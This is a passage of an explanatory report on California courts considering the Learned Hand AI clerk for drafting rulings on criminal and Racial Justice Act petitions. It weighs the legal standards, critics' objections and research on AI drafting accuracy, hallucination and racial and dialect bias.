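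| Order to show cause | Facts that, if true, create a substantial likelihood of a violation | An order to proceed, or a reasoned denial |
| Evidentiary hearing | That a violation more likely than not occurred | A summary of the evidence and draft findings |

A "substantial likelihood" means more than a possibility, but it is a lower standard than "more likely than not." The request for records can also come at other points, and the State Public Defender can get a prisoner a lawyer just by asking the court to appoint one.

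The biggest difference from an ordinary habeas case is that the prisoner can get a lawyer earlier. In 2025, the judges in *McIntosh* held that a trial court must make separate decisions about whether to appoint a lawyer and whether the prisoner has made a prima facie showing. Legislators endorsed that decision later that year. They called the threshold for getting a lawyer "extremely low" and complained that courts had refused lawyers in these cases far more often than they had appointed them.

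If a prisoner proves that racial bias tainted the conviction, the judge must normally vacate it and order new proceedings. If the bias affected only the sentence, the judge must impose a new one that is no harsher. For judgments from before 2021, the state can defeat a claim about biased conduct or language by proving beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation did not contribute to the result. Any violation also rules out the death penalty.

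People who have left custody instead file a motion to vacate, which legally entitles them to a hearing and an appeal. A court can reject a claim from someone still in prison based on the written filings alone, with no hearing or right to appeal.

### A tentative decision to deny or advance

According to one judge, the software discussed at the luncheon would draft a tentative decision to deny a petition or advance it. Current law requires at least two decisions at this stage. The judge must first decide whether the petition contains a plausible allegation and, if it does, appoint a lawyer for a prisoner who cannot afford one. The judge then decides whether the prisoner has made a prima facie showing, which is a harder test, and a newly appointed lawyer may amend the petition before the judge applies it. If the draft skips to the harder test, some prisoners who should get a lawyer will not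 get one.

The California Court of Appeal's *In re Tommie Lawson Lynex* (2026) concerns a Los Angeles judge who made this mistake, and the record mentions no use of AI. Lynex, who is serving 50 years to life for murder and identifies himself as African American, filed a petition without a lawyer in January 2025. He attached a chart from the district attorney's office showing that far more Black than White defendants faced murder charges with a particular gun allegation from 1998 to 2000. The judge denied the petition six weeks later, saying that Lynex had not made a prima facie showing and so could not have a lawyer, and that the court had already rejected a similar claim in 2024.

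Lynex wrote his own petition to the Court of Appeal. In August 2025 the appeal judges told the trial court to appoint a lawyer or explain why it should not have to. The trial court kept its order and repeated its reasons, although *McIntosh* had been law for five months. In January 2026 the Court of Appeal ordered it to vacate the denial. The district attorney conceded that the trial court had used the wrong standard, but argued that Lynex would lose under the right one too, because a racial breakdown of offenders does not show who escaped the charge. The appeal judges left that question to the trial court. After nearly a year, Lynex had won a new review of his request but did not yet have a lawyer.

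Most prisoners would probably not have got that far. If the software wrongly proposes denial and the judge agrees, the only person with a reason to challenge the order is a prisoner who may not understand it. If it wrongly proposes advancing a weak petition, the prosecutor will object, and the judge can reject the petition after hearing from both sides. Wrongful denials are therefore much less likely to be noticed, and a court that judged the tool by complaints would mostly hear about petitions the tool had let through.

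A wrongful denial can also hurt the prisoner's next petition. Under the Act, a court can't reject a petition as repetitive if it is the prisoner's first or is based on new evidence that the prisoner could not have found earlier with due diligence. A prisoner who refiles the same claim with a clearer explanation may not have that protection. Lynex's 2024 loss was one of the grounds for denying the 2025 petition. The appeal judges held that a prisoner can get a lawyer without first overcoming the bar on repetitive petitions, but the bar could still matter later.

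A finished draft is also most tempting when a judge wants to deny a petition. A judge who finds no prima facie showing must state the factual and legal basis for that conclusion, and so has to work out why the petition fails. Software that supplies a page of plausible reasons would formally satisfy the requirement but remove much of the reasoning that makes it useful.

A second invented case shows what such a page might look like. A Black man serving 30 years for a 2009 robbery in Los Angeles sends the court a handwritten petition and asks it to appoint a lawyer because he cannot afford one. He quotes the prosecutor's closing argument: "He came out of the hood like a predator, looking for prey on a quiet street." He attaches the transcript page, cites the wrong section of the Penal Code and does not explain why he waited so long to file.

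The judge should almost certainly appoint a lawyer. The prosecutor's sentence contains two of the words on the legislators' list and describes the defendant as something close to a hunting animal. Because the claim is about language in court, the prisoner doesn't need statistics or proof of intent. He might still lose if the full transcript shows that the prosecutor was repeating a witness's words, or if the state proves that the remark made no difference to the verdict. A lawyer could get the transcript and check.

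Now suppose the software produces this draft:

> Petitioner alleges that the prosecutor used harsh language in closing argument. The remarks describe the manner of the offence and do not refer to race. Petitioner offers no evidence of discriminatory intent and no comparison with similarly situated defendants. He has therefore not made a prima facie showing, and the court denies his request for counsel.

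The draft reads like a competent order, but nearly everything in it is wrong or irrelevant. The Act covers implicit appeals to bias, intent does not matter, and comparisons apply to claims about charging and sentencing. The draft also uses the prima facie test, which is the wrong test for appointing a lawyer. A citation checker would not catch these errors, because the draft contains no invented cases. The phrase "harsh language" may do the most damage, because a judge who reads only the draft will not see the words "hood" and "predator".

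Riverside's court has handled a petition of this general kind. Taiwan Reed, who is African American, complained that prosecutors and police witnesses had called him a "gorilla pimp" at trial, the Daily Journal reported. The phrase is also slang for a pimp who rules by violence, so a draft could easily have presented it as a neutral description of the crime. The Riverside judge found the allegations plausible and issued an order to show cause.

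None of this proves that software would screen petitions worse than judges do. The legislators complained about human judges, and a human judge applied the wrong test to Lynex. Giving Learned Hand a judge's earlier rulings as samples would be a poor idea here if they include denials under the old standard. But a tool with access to current law could be good at catching plain legal errors, such as requiring a prima facie showing before appointing a lawyer.

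A court that wanted help with these petitions could use the software only to flag those that seem to deserve a lawyer and to check denials that judges had written themselves, never to draft a denial. A mistaken flag would take up some of the court's time and perhaps add a lawyer's fee. With such a check, the judge in Lynex's case might have learned in September 2025 that *McIntosh* had already rejected the test in the order.

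## Who objected, and how did the courts and the company answer?

Two judges, the district attorney and a deputy public defender in Los Angeles County told Mihalovich and Johnson that they opposed or distrusted using Learned Hand in criminal cases. The courts and the company mostly replied that they had no plans to use it that way and that a human judge would always decide. Nobody quoted in the article argued for using the tool on criminal motions now, so the arguments for doing so have to be drawn from what Klapper and court leaders say about the tool in general.

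Since April, several retired judges and Riff, the head of the Los Angeles court's civil division, had been arguing in the Daily Journal about AI drafts, mostly in general rather than in criminal cases.

### The prosecutor and the public defender

Hochman, the district attorney, objects because he fears AI could get a ruling wrong and send someone to prison who shouldn't be there, or let off someone who should be. His greatest concern was that the contract included suppression and post-conviction motions, which he called "two incredibly important motions in the criminal justice system".

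Hochman also distrusts the tool because he doesn't know "all of the inputs that AI is using to make its decision". Klapper answers this kind of worry by saying that judges can check the sources themselves. "We don't just tell the judges to trust us," he said in March, as KFI AM 640 reported. This only partly answers the concern, because a link shows which document supports a sentence but not why the software left out another document or treated one argument as stronger. Hochman's prosecutors would not see the links anyway, because only the court has the tool.

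He does think AI is inevitable and would give it low-level, repetitive tasks, but it is hard to decide which tasks those are. Summarising a long record is repetitive, yet one of the two anonymous judges wouldn't trust the tool to summarise a Racial Justice Act petition. A court with hundreds of these petitions might come to see screening them as routine too.

Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in Racial Justice Act cases, said it would be "highly problematic and bordering on unethical" for a judge to review such petitions with the tool. She described the petitions as "incredibly nuanced" and unlike anything else in the legal system. In her view, words with racial undertones are far beyond what AI could handle.

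Her argument is strongest on racially coded language, because California's justices disagree about how to read it, leaving few reliable rulings for software to follow. The claim that no AI could interpret such language is harder to defend. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about race and slang, and a good one can probably explain why a phrase like "gorilla pimp" might be a racial insult. It is much less clear that it would identify the problem unprompted while drafting an order about something else.

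Klapper, the founder, concedes much of this. He said he understood why people might be very concerned, and that he was more hesitant about criminal work "because there are liberty interests at stake", the same reason Hochman gave. He also said any Racial Justice Act module would first need an evaluation for bias. He and the critics agree that criminal cases are different, but disagree about whether testing could ever make the tool good enough for that work.

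Prosecutors and public defenders both object to the software, even though public defenders help people bring claims under the Act and prosecutors often oppose those claims. If either group expected the software to favour its own side, that group would have a reason to welcome it, or at least to keep quiet. Their agreement suggests that neither group expects an advantage, or that neither can tell which side the software's mistakes would favour.

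The agreement is narrower than it looks, though, because Lashley-Haynes was talking about Racial Justice Act petitions and Hochman about suppression motions and post-conviction relief generally. Both were also making predictions, since no court is known to have tried Learned Hand on a criminal motion.

### Would a draft be different from a research attorney's memo?

The judge who described the luncheon proposal called it "an extremely perilous road to go down". The judge expected significant inaccuracy and also worried that judges reading the tool's drafts would use its analysis as a reference point "and then get stuck to that initial analysis".

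An anonymous Los Angeles judge had said much the same in March, also using the phrase "reference point", according to KFI AM 640. This may be the same judge, so the two reports together include either two or three dissenting judges.

Hochman made a similar point in March, saying that even a law clerk's proposed result "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. If that's true, judges have faced this problem for as long as they have had clerks, which helps the court's case. Oftring, the court's spokesman, relied on the comparison with clerks, saying that help from research attorneys and clerks "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role". This is probably the court's best argument, because anyone who accepts memos from research attorneys has to explain why a memo from software is worse.

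Two retired judges have objected to comparing the AI clerk to human research attorneys. Arthur Gilbert, a retired appeal justice who still sits temporarily on the Court of Appeal, called the comparison "sheer nonsense" in *Enough is enough or alternative intent* (2026). Research attorneys, he wrote, are human beings "with whom we talk, argue and discuss". Kralik, who spent sixteen years on the Los Angeles court, argued that a judge can train a research attorney, ignore one or have one reassigned. He threw away some attorneys' work because he didn't need "a third bad brief" on top of the two from the parties, but he came to trust other attorneys.

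Learned Hand's users can reject its drafts and ask it follow-up questions, so this difference is partly one of degree. Kralik's better point is that the software's mistakes may spread further. A research attorney who misreads a case affects the few judges who rely on that attorney, but the same misreading by the software may reach every judge who uses it. The company could reply that a repeated mistake is easier to find and that one correction fixes it everywhere, which is true as long as someone is looking for it.

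Court leaders have been firmest in saying that judges will decide cases. In September, Riff replied to Kralik's column, *Keep humans on the bench*, that the court "agrees 100% with the headline" and that human judges would always make the adjudicative decisions. In an April letter to the Daily Journal, Riff had quoted a promise by Sergio Tapia, the court's presiding judge, that the tool would not compromise judges' independence.

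These promises would rule out letting software decide cases, but they don't do much to address the anonymous judges' concern about a human deciding after reading the software's answer.

The Los Angeles court requires a judge to review and edit an AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. Kralik proposes a more demanding rule in *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026). He accepts AI as an aid, provided that judges themselves read the main filings and evidence, work through the reasoning and write the core of each ruling. A judge could satisfy the court's rule by changing a few sentences in a draft denial, but that would not satisfy Kralik's.

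In an odd exchange in April, Gilbert (2026) suggested in *'The horror! The horror!'* that AI might be "an insidious worm burrowing in our brains", then had ChatGPT write two paragraphs of the column, which he revealed immediately afterwards. Riff's letter accused him of "catastrophizing" and attributed to him a line about "a digital oracle" that ChatGPT had written. The mistake was minor, because Gilbert had published the words under his own name, and it is little evidence of whether Riff would sign a bad ruling. But it does show how easily a careful reader can mistake AI-written prose for a colleague's.

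### Individual treatment and public confidence

The luncheon judge also said that AI screening "dehumanizes the whole process" and would bring back "a one-size-fits-all style of justice". This objection is especially strong in Racial Justice Act cases, because prisoners who file these petitions are often complaining that they were treated as a racial stereotype instead of a person. If software drafted the answer and a judge approved it in a few minutes, a prisoner could feel treated that way again, even if the answer were legally correct.

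Klapper sees more uniformity as a benefit. Kralik quotes him as hoping that people will get "the same justice in Richmond, Virginia as you do in Richmond, California". This argument has some merit, since two prisoners with the same claim shouldn't get different results because one petition reached a tired judge.

Kralik thinks a lack of independent thinking is the more serious problem. He argues that when the law is unclear, trial judges who reach different answers give the higher courts a better range of views to choose from. That is a good argument for questions that are still open in many cases, such as whether a particular metaphor appeals to racial bias, but a poor one for settled rules, such as whether a prisoner must make a prima facie showing before getting a lawyer. Tommie Lawson Lynex lost most of a year because a judge got that rule wrong.

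Both sides also say they are protecting public confidence. One of the anonymous judges called the luncheon idea "outrageous" and predicted that it would erode confidence in the courts' competence and fairness. In *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026), Bridget Mary McCormack argues that overworked courts and declining confidence are the real concern, and that AI would assist judges without replacing them. She is a former chief justice of Michigan, whose supreme court became a Learned Hand customer in 2025.

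Michael Kelley, a sitting judge in Paso Robles, answered her a week later in *Does the future of judging look like Billings Learned Hand* (Kelley, 2026). He accepted that AI may make courts more efficient, but not that it can replace the human reasoning that gives written decisions their legitimacy. Kelley signed his letter, which somewhat supports Kralik's view that judges can discuss this subject under their own names, though doing so was presumably easier for a judge who doesn't work for the Los Angeles court.

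Slayton, the court's executive officer, seems to accept that courts risk backlogs if they move too slowly on AI and risk losing public trust if they move too quickly. The American Arbitration Association's podcast page *How AI Supports Access to Justice in Los Angeles Courts* describes him discussing both risks.

Californians elect their superior court judges, so voters may also get a say. In April, before the possible criminal uses had attracted much attention, *Artificial Justice?* (Zavala, 2026), a piece for the League of Women Voters in the Pasadena area, suggested asking judicial candidates what they thought of AI in judicial decisions and what safeguards they would support.

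### Bias that someone can measure

Klapper told Mihalovich and Johnson that Learned Hand can be tested for bias, which he considers an advantage over human judges. "I'm not saying my machine isn't even biased," he said. "I'm saying we can test it and people have tested it."

The argument has some merit because a tester can give software the same petition a thousand times, changing only the prisoner's race, and count how often the recommendation changes. Nobody can test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the petition. The Racial Justice Act also exists because of human bias, so critics can't treat human judgment as a neutral baseline.

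Kralik calls the company's claim that the tool is "built for impartiality" naïve. He asks who would judge the software's impartiality, how they would measure it, and how a litigant is supposed to find the programmers. A human judge's mistakes are public, he writes, and the judge answers to the appeals courts and to the Commission on Judicial Performance, the state body that disciplines judges. The court could fairly respond that a judge who signs a biased draft is still answerable for it, but the judge can be held to account only if someone can see the bias in the signed order.

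The company had published no test results when CalMatters reported, so for now the public has to take the testing on trust. A test for this job would also be hard to design. Swapping the defendant's race is a good way to find bias when race should make no difference. But whether a prosecutor's remark was racist can depend on the race of the person it described, so some of the answers should change when the race does.

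### Who should pay for the backlog

Klapper's case for an AI clerk depends on his claim that hiring can't keep pace with filings. Kralik would still hire, estimating that California needs at least 100 more judges and justices, and he says the people whose policies created the workload should pay for the new positions. He also asks why a court is spending about $300,000 to help a private company refine its product, when the company could be paying the court.

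That's a fair question about a pilot, but the money would cover only a small part of the cost of 100 judges. Court leaders don't control how many judgeships the state creates, and they must handle this year's filings with their current staff. Kabateck and Karnikian say Riff presents the tool as a complement to judges and clerks. Even Gilbert concedes a little, supposing that "we must fight technology with... technology" now that AI-written briefs are flooding the courts.

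Kralik also wants courts to disclose their use of such programs, let judges refuse them, and avoid any that litigants can't use themselves. He is affiliated with ADR Services, a private arbitration and mediation firm whose policy bars its arbitrators from having AI make factual findings, decide credibility or draft awards. The firm competes with the public courts for some civil disputes, so it has a commercial interest in offering human judgment, but that doesn't make the policy a bad model.

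### The promise to wait

The Los Angeles court's main reply on criminal cases is that it will evaluate the tool first. "The court is being very deliberate and careful," Slayton told Mihalovich and Johnson. Jessner, the judge who chairs the technology committee, said courts have "a duty and obligation to explore" whether AI has a place in their work.

This position is reasonable. The objectors don't know how well the tool would perform, and a careful trial on old cases is one of the few ways to find out. A court that refused to test the tool would have no better way to deal with its backlog, and its judges might start using ordinary chatbots instead.

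The weakness is in who is exploring the tool's use in criminal cases. Jessner, the judge best placed to ask hard questions about that use, learned only recently that the tool might go beyond civil cases. Slayton said court leaders must first be comfortable with it, but he did not describe any role for prosecutors or public defenders in that judgment.

Riverside has made fewer promises because its plans are more limited. For now, Galkin is asking only whether the tool helps staff, which is enough for a small trial with seven attorneys. That would be the wrong test for a prisoner's petition, because a tool that quickly wrote plausible denials would help staff a great deal.

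### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. A person could believe that a prisoner deserves a human reader even if software would read the petition more accurately. But the two sides also expect different answers to several factual questions:

- How often would the tool's drafts on criminal motions be wrong, compared with the work of research attorneys who are short of time?
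- Can testing detect racial bias in the way the software reads coded language, as well as in the results it recommends?
- Do judges rule differently when they see a draft before forming their own view, and does it matter whether a person or a program wrote it?
- How much time does the tool save once someone has properly checked its work?
- Would AI drafts damage public confidence in the courts more than long delays do?

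## How accurate and even-handed are AI drafts of legal rulings?

Nobody outside the company and its customers knows how often Learned Hand's drafts are wrong. Research on similar software has found that recent language models are very good at applying a clear rule to settled facts, and in one experiment they did so far more reliably than federal judges. They are worse at noticing when a real case doesn't support the point someone cites it for. In several tests, legally irrelevant details also changed what models produced. Almost none of this research deals with criminal motions in California.

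### What the company and the courts have published

The company had not published results from its accuracy and bias tests when Mihalovich and Johnson reported in May, and it appears not to have published any by early December 2026. Companies that sell AI to lawyers rarely publish such figures, so their absence isn't evidence that the tests went badly. "We know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems," the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026).

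Michigan's supreme court compared the tool's work with its own before signing a contract. In the March announcement of the Los Angeles pilot on Business Wire, Klapper thanked the court for putting the company through "a rigorous evaluation", but by May the court was describing its evaluation as work still to be done. Neither court seems to have published what it found.

The Los Angeles court's quarterly reviews use law-clerk standards, with no stated method or pass mark. That may be enough for supervising a clerk, but to decide whether to extend the software to criminal cases, the court would need to know how often the tool fails and in which kinds of case.

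Who runs the test also matters. In July 2026, Guha, Zhang and colleagues explained in *There is no free benchmark* how many choices go into a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring software. A vendor can pick tasks that suit its product, fill the test with easy examples, or report an average that hides the worst results. The legal AI company Paxton AI advertised a score above 94% on a test of identifying whether later cases treat an earlier one favourably. The examples in that test were so easy that programs that only count words score almost perfectly on them.

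### Invented cases and misused ones

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often language models guess. The rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a few weeks earlier, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

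These are not overall error rates, since a model that answers nearly every question correctly and guesses at the rest can score badly. But the scores vary greatly, and Learned Hand uses models from all three companies. Nobody has reported which versions it uses, or for which tasks.

A tool that works from supplied documents should do better than these figures when the documents contain the answer, because the model can read the police report, for example, instead of relying on memory. The tool may do worse when the documents don't contain the answer or the search retrieves the wrong ones. If a petition omits when the prisoner found new evidence, a model that tends to guess may supply a date and link it to a real page of the petition. A busy reader is more likely to believe that date than a chatbot's answer with no source.

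AI legal research tools can hallucinate even when they draw on real sources. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both claimed to have reduced or eliminated hallucination, and Magesh and Surani (2025) led a study that tested such claims. A Thomson Reuters tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, according to Guha and colleagues. The company responded with a previously unreleased internal error rate of 10%. Both rates could be right if the company tested its tool on easier questions, but it did not publish them. The underlying models have improved a lot since then, so neither rate is a good estimate for Learned Hand.

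*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a more recent paper by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton, tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. GPT-5.1, the model from late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, significantly worse than some earlier versions. It also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones.

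Those models wrote without a checker. The researchers then tested whether a model could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs filed by lawyers between 2012 and 2021, and GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught 82.8% of the errors overall.

| Planted error | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
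| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not word for word | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The result on page numbers was poor because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. A court tool with a commercial database might do much better. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may have improved on all these figures. The software also found more than ten citation errors that the original lawyers had missed.

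The 84% matters most for a tool like Learned Hand. Software can now catch nearly all invented cases, which get the most press, but about one misused case in six got through, and a judge is least likely to spot that error without reading the case. These figures also leave out false alarms. A checker that flagged half the good citations would waste a research attorney's time, however many bad ones it caught.

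### Applying the law to the facts

The best evidence in favour of AI drafts comes from an experiment with real judges. In an earlier study, Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law should govern a car accident. A passenger had won $750,000 for pain and suffering. Kansas law would cut the award to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit.

Which state's law applied depended on where the judge was sitting. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the closest relationship to the case, which the researchers designed to be the state where both people lived. The researchers also varied the place of the accident and made either the driver or the passenger more sympathetic, which gave eight versions. The judges had 50 minutes, both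 sides' briefs, all the cited law and a set of findings made by an earlier judge.

The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to GPT-5, which was correct in every run, as was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Only some older models, which lack the step-by-step reasoning of newer ones, did worse than the judges. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic side.

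*Judge AI* (2026), an earlier study by the same pair, tested an older model, GPT-4o, on a war crimes case. The model followed precedent more closely than professional judges did, who tended to favour a sympathetic defendant. It behaved more like the law students in the original research.

Critics of AI drafts should take this result seriously. It suggests that a current model given the right cases would rarely make the mistake made in Tommie Lawson Lynex's case, where the rule was clear.

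There are two reasons not to read more into this result. First, an answer counted as "correct" if it matched what the researchers had decided the law required. Posner and Saran point out that a judge applying South Dakota's standard may have been using the discretion it allows. Some legal scholars also think judges are right to bend a formal rule when it produces an unjust outcome, and on that view, always following the rule is a defect. Second, the file already contained the findings of fact, and making those findings is often the hardest part of ruling on a motion to suppress.

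Older models could give different answers to the same legal question. In a 2025 test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, which Posner and Saran cite, models chose which side should win in invented disputes. Some models were inconsistent on up to half of the disputes, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Newer models seem much steadier, but anyone testing a court tool should still run each motion several times.

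Many questions in criminal law also have no firm rule, such as whether a search was reasonable. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about reasonableness to people and to 26 models in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, and found that the models' answers generally followed the people's. That is reassuring for many purposes, but less so for Racial Justice Act petitions, which may depend on coded language that many ordinary people would miss.

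### Details that should make no difference

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, looked for unfairness by changing one detail of a case at a time. In 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, they rewrote facts such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out crimes where the detail legally matters, as a defendant's occupation does in a bribery case. This produced 177,100 case descriptions covering 65 kinds of detail, which they used to ask 16 models for prison sentences. Since nothing relevant had changed, a fair model would give the same sentence for every version of a case.

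The simplest of the researchers' three measures is inconsistency, the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the irrelevant detail does. They averaged it across the kinds of detail, giving more weight to those with more cases, and found a rate of more than 15% across the 15 models in the main analysis. Inconsistency includes noise as well as prejudice. If a model gives a rich defendant one month more in one case and one month less in the next, both changes count as inconsistency even though the model shows no overall preference.

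Bias means that sentences shift in a particular direction. To find it, the researchers compared each version of a case only with other versions of the same case, so that differences between crimes could not distort the result. They made 96 such comparisons per model. Their test was loose enough that chance alone would produce an apparent bias in one comparison out of ten, so even a perfectly fair model would show about ten apparent biases. Of the 15 models, 14 had more than chance could explain. The defendant's wealth, for example, significantly affected sentences in 10 of 13 models.

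The third measure, unequal error, compares the proposed sentences with those the human judges gave. Suppose judges gave a man and a woman 150 months each, and a model proposes 100 for the man and 200 for the woman. The model is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both, because it is 50 months off each time. If it proposed 150 for the man and 200 for the woman, its errors would be unequal, because it would be accurate for the man and 50 months off for the woman. Fourteen of the 15 models had unequal errors somewhere.

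The biases often matched those that other researchers have found in human judges. When a defendant's sex made a difference, women usually got shorter sentences. Defendants registered as rural residents usually got longer ones. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased, presumably because they had learned the judges' habits along with the law.

These numbers shouldn't be applied to Learned Hand. The study used Chinese law and mostly small or medium-sized models from 2025 or earlier, and the models missed the real sentence by more than five years on average. They also proposed sentences, whereas a court tool drafts a reasoned order from a file. But newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones, and the one reasoning model was not clearly better. A court therefore can't assume that newer models have fixed the problem, but the study's method would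 be easy to copy.

### Race and dialect

Tests that change only a person's name or stated race now give less alarming results than many people expect. Knowledge at Wharton describes a hiring study in which researchers swapped names and pronouns in job applications and had 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate them. Women and racial minorities scored slightly higher than White men, usually by a few percentage points. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected when training the models to avoid bias. A court couldn't accept even a small bias in either direction, but critics of AI in criminal justice usually describe a different pattern.

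Dialect bias is more worrying. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models were prejudiced against people who write in African American English, even when nobody mentioned race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) explains that the researchers wrote pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and measured how strongly each led a model to predict various adjectives about the writer. The African American English versions drew more negative stereotypes. When the researchers stated the person's race, the same models were much more favourable.

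*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) still found bias against African American English, both when models rated tweets one at a time and when they compared them directly. The bias was larger in direct comparisons, and it grew further when the researchers named the dialect.

Many prisoners write their own petitions, and some will write in this dialect. A model might call such a petition vague or unsupported but find the same claim plausible in standard English. None of these studies had a model screen petitions, so nobody knows whether the effect would appear when the software has to apply legal tests rather than just give an impression. A court could find out cheaply by having someone rewrite a few hundred petitions in the other dialect, keeping every fact the same, and comparing the AI drafts for the two versions.

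A name-swapping test would not detect this kind of bias. The tweet study suggests that the bias could get worse if a court used software to rank petitions against each other to decide which deserved attention first.

### How many cases a test needs

If a court had experienced lawyers check 100 AI drafts on motions already decided and they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%.

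If the tool makes a serious error in 3% of cases, the chance of getting through 100 cases without one is 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5%. Statisticians usually treat anything less likely than that as too much of a coincidence, so 100 cases without a serious error rule out error rates above roughly 3%, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives this limit approximately, a shortcut known as the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that serious errors happen less than once in a thousand cases, a court would need about 3,000 motions without one.

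A rate of 3% would mean about 30 serious errors in every 1,000 petitions. This calculation assumes that the checkers notice every serious error. If they notice only four in five, the upper limit rises to nearly 4%. The calculation also assumes that the 100 motions are a random sample of those the tool will later handle, so finding no serious errors in civil summary judgment motions would not establish an upper limit on the error rate for motions to suppress.

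Detecting a racial gap takes far more cases. If the tool made serious errors on 3% of White prisoners' petitions and 5% of Black prisoners' petitions, we would expect three errors against five in 100 petitions from each group, a difference that often arises by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a court would need about 1,500 petitions from each group. If the gap were 3% against 4%, it would need about 5,300 from each. The samples must be this large because serious errors are rare and the test has to estimate two rates, each with its own random variation. If a lawyer needed one hour to check each petition, even the 3,000 petitions in the first example would take a year and a half of full-time work.

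Changing details in the same petition is much more efficient because everything else stays fixed. Suppose a court runs 1,000 motions to suppress through the AI twice, changing only details that suggest the defendant's race, and the recommendation changes in 40 of them. If 30 of those changes go against Black defendants and 10 go the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about twice in a thousand tries. The court also wouldn't need a lawyer to grade every draft, since it would only be comparing recommendations.

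This partly supports Klapper's claim that machine bias can be tested, but the method detects only the bias testers thought to look for. It can't show whether the tool does worse on the petitions Black prisoners actually send, which may differ from White prisoners' petitions in length, dialect or the records the prisoners could get.

The court would also need separate results for the cases that matter most. Guha and colleagues describe software for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays that scored 0.87 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.77 for patients whom doctors had not yet treated, who most needed the diagnosis. A court tool could easily have a similar weakness with handwritten petitions from people without lawyers, and a good average score on professionally written motions would hide it.

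### What counts as the right answer

A test also needs an answer key, and the obvious one is the judge's decision. Los Angeles has many decided motions and is already using them in its pilot. This is a reasonable place to start for routine civil motions, although the 61 federal judges show how unreliable a single judge's ruling can be. If half the judges would have ruled the other way, agreement with the assigned judge is weak evidence that a draft is right.

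Agreement with past rulings would be a bad measure of accuracy for Racial Justice Act petitions, because the claim is that the courts' own past decisions were biased. A tool that matched 98% of past denials might have learned to repeat old mistakes. In the Chinese sentencing study, the models that agreed more closely with real judges were also more biased.

A better answer key would come from people who decide each petition again under current law, without seeing the original ruling or the software's draft. A panel might include a retired judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Where they all agree, the court could count a different answer in the draft as an error. Where they disagree, it could check whether the draft identified the question as open, which is probably more useful than guessing the majority's view. Decisions that the Court of Appeal has reversed would also make good test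 cases, if the testers removed the appeal ruling from the file.

Judging the quality of the writing and reasoning is harder. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced good, middling and poor AI-written versions of work on 30 legal tasks and had practising lawyers assess them. In some assessments the lawyers used a detailed marking scheme, and in others they chose the better of two drafts. The direct comparisons came much closer to the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the marking schemes (1 is a perfect match), and took less than half the time.

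The Los Angeles court's list of standards resembles a marking scheme, so this finding is directly relevant to its quarterly reviews. Reviewers would probably learn more by comparing an AI memo with a research attorney's memo on the same motion, without knowing which was which. The court would also need to count serious errors in both kinds of memo, because the better of two drafts can still contain an error that keeps someone in prison.

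Counting errors in both AI and human drafts would also make the test fair to the software. A 3% error rate would be easier to accept if overworked research attorneys made serious mistakes in 6% of cases. No such figure seems to exist for California's courts, so a court that wanted to show that an AI clerk was good enough would have to measure how often its human clerks make mistakes.

Testing on this scale is expensive, but a court doesn't have to leave it to the vendor. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, in which judges could try out leading models themselves. California's courts could share one, along with a bank of old motions and agreed answers that no vendor had seen. They would need to repeat the tests whenever Learned Hand switched to a new model, because the earlier results may not apply to it.

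## Would a judge's review catch the errors?

A careful review should catch most invented cases and false facts, because the reviewer can compare the draft with its sources. It is much less likely to catch a draft that cites real cases accurately but still gets the answer wrong, because nothing in it looks wrong. The Los Angeles court's main safeguard against both problems is its rule that a judge must review and edit an AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

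### Two federal orders

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued orders full of mistakes that AI had helped to produce.

The first came from Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, who was handling a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. The opinion appeared on 30 June and attributed fake quotes to the defendants. Three weeks later, their lawyers wrote to the court about the errors, and the judge withdrew the opinion. In a letter answering questions from Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Neals (2025) said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which both the judge's rules and the law school's prohibited.

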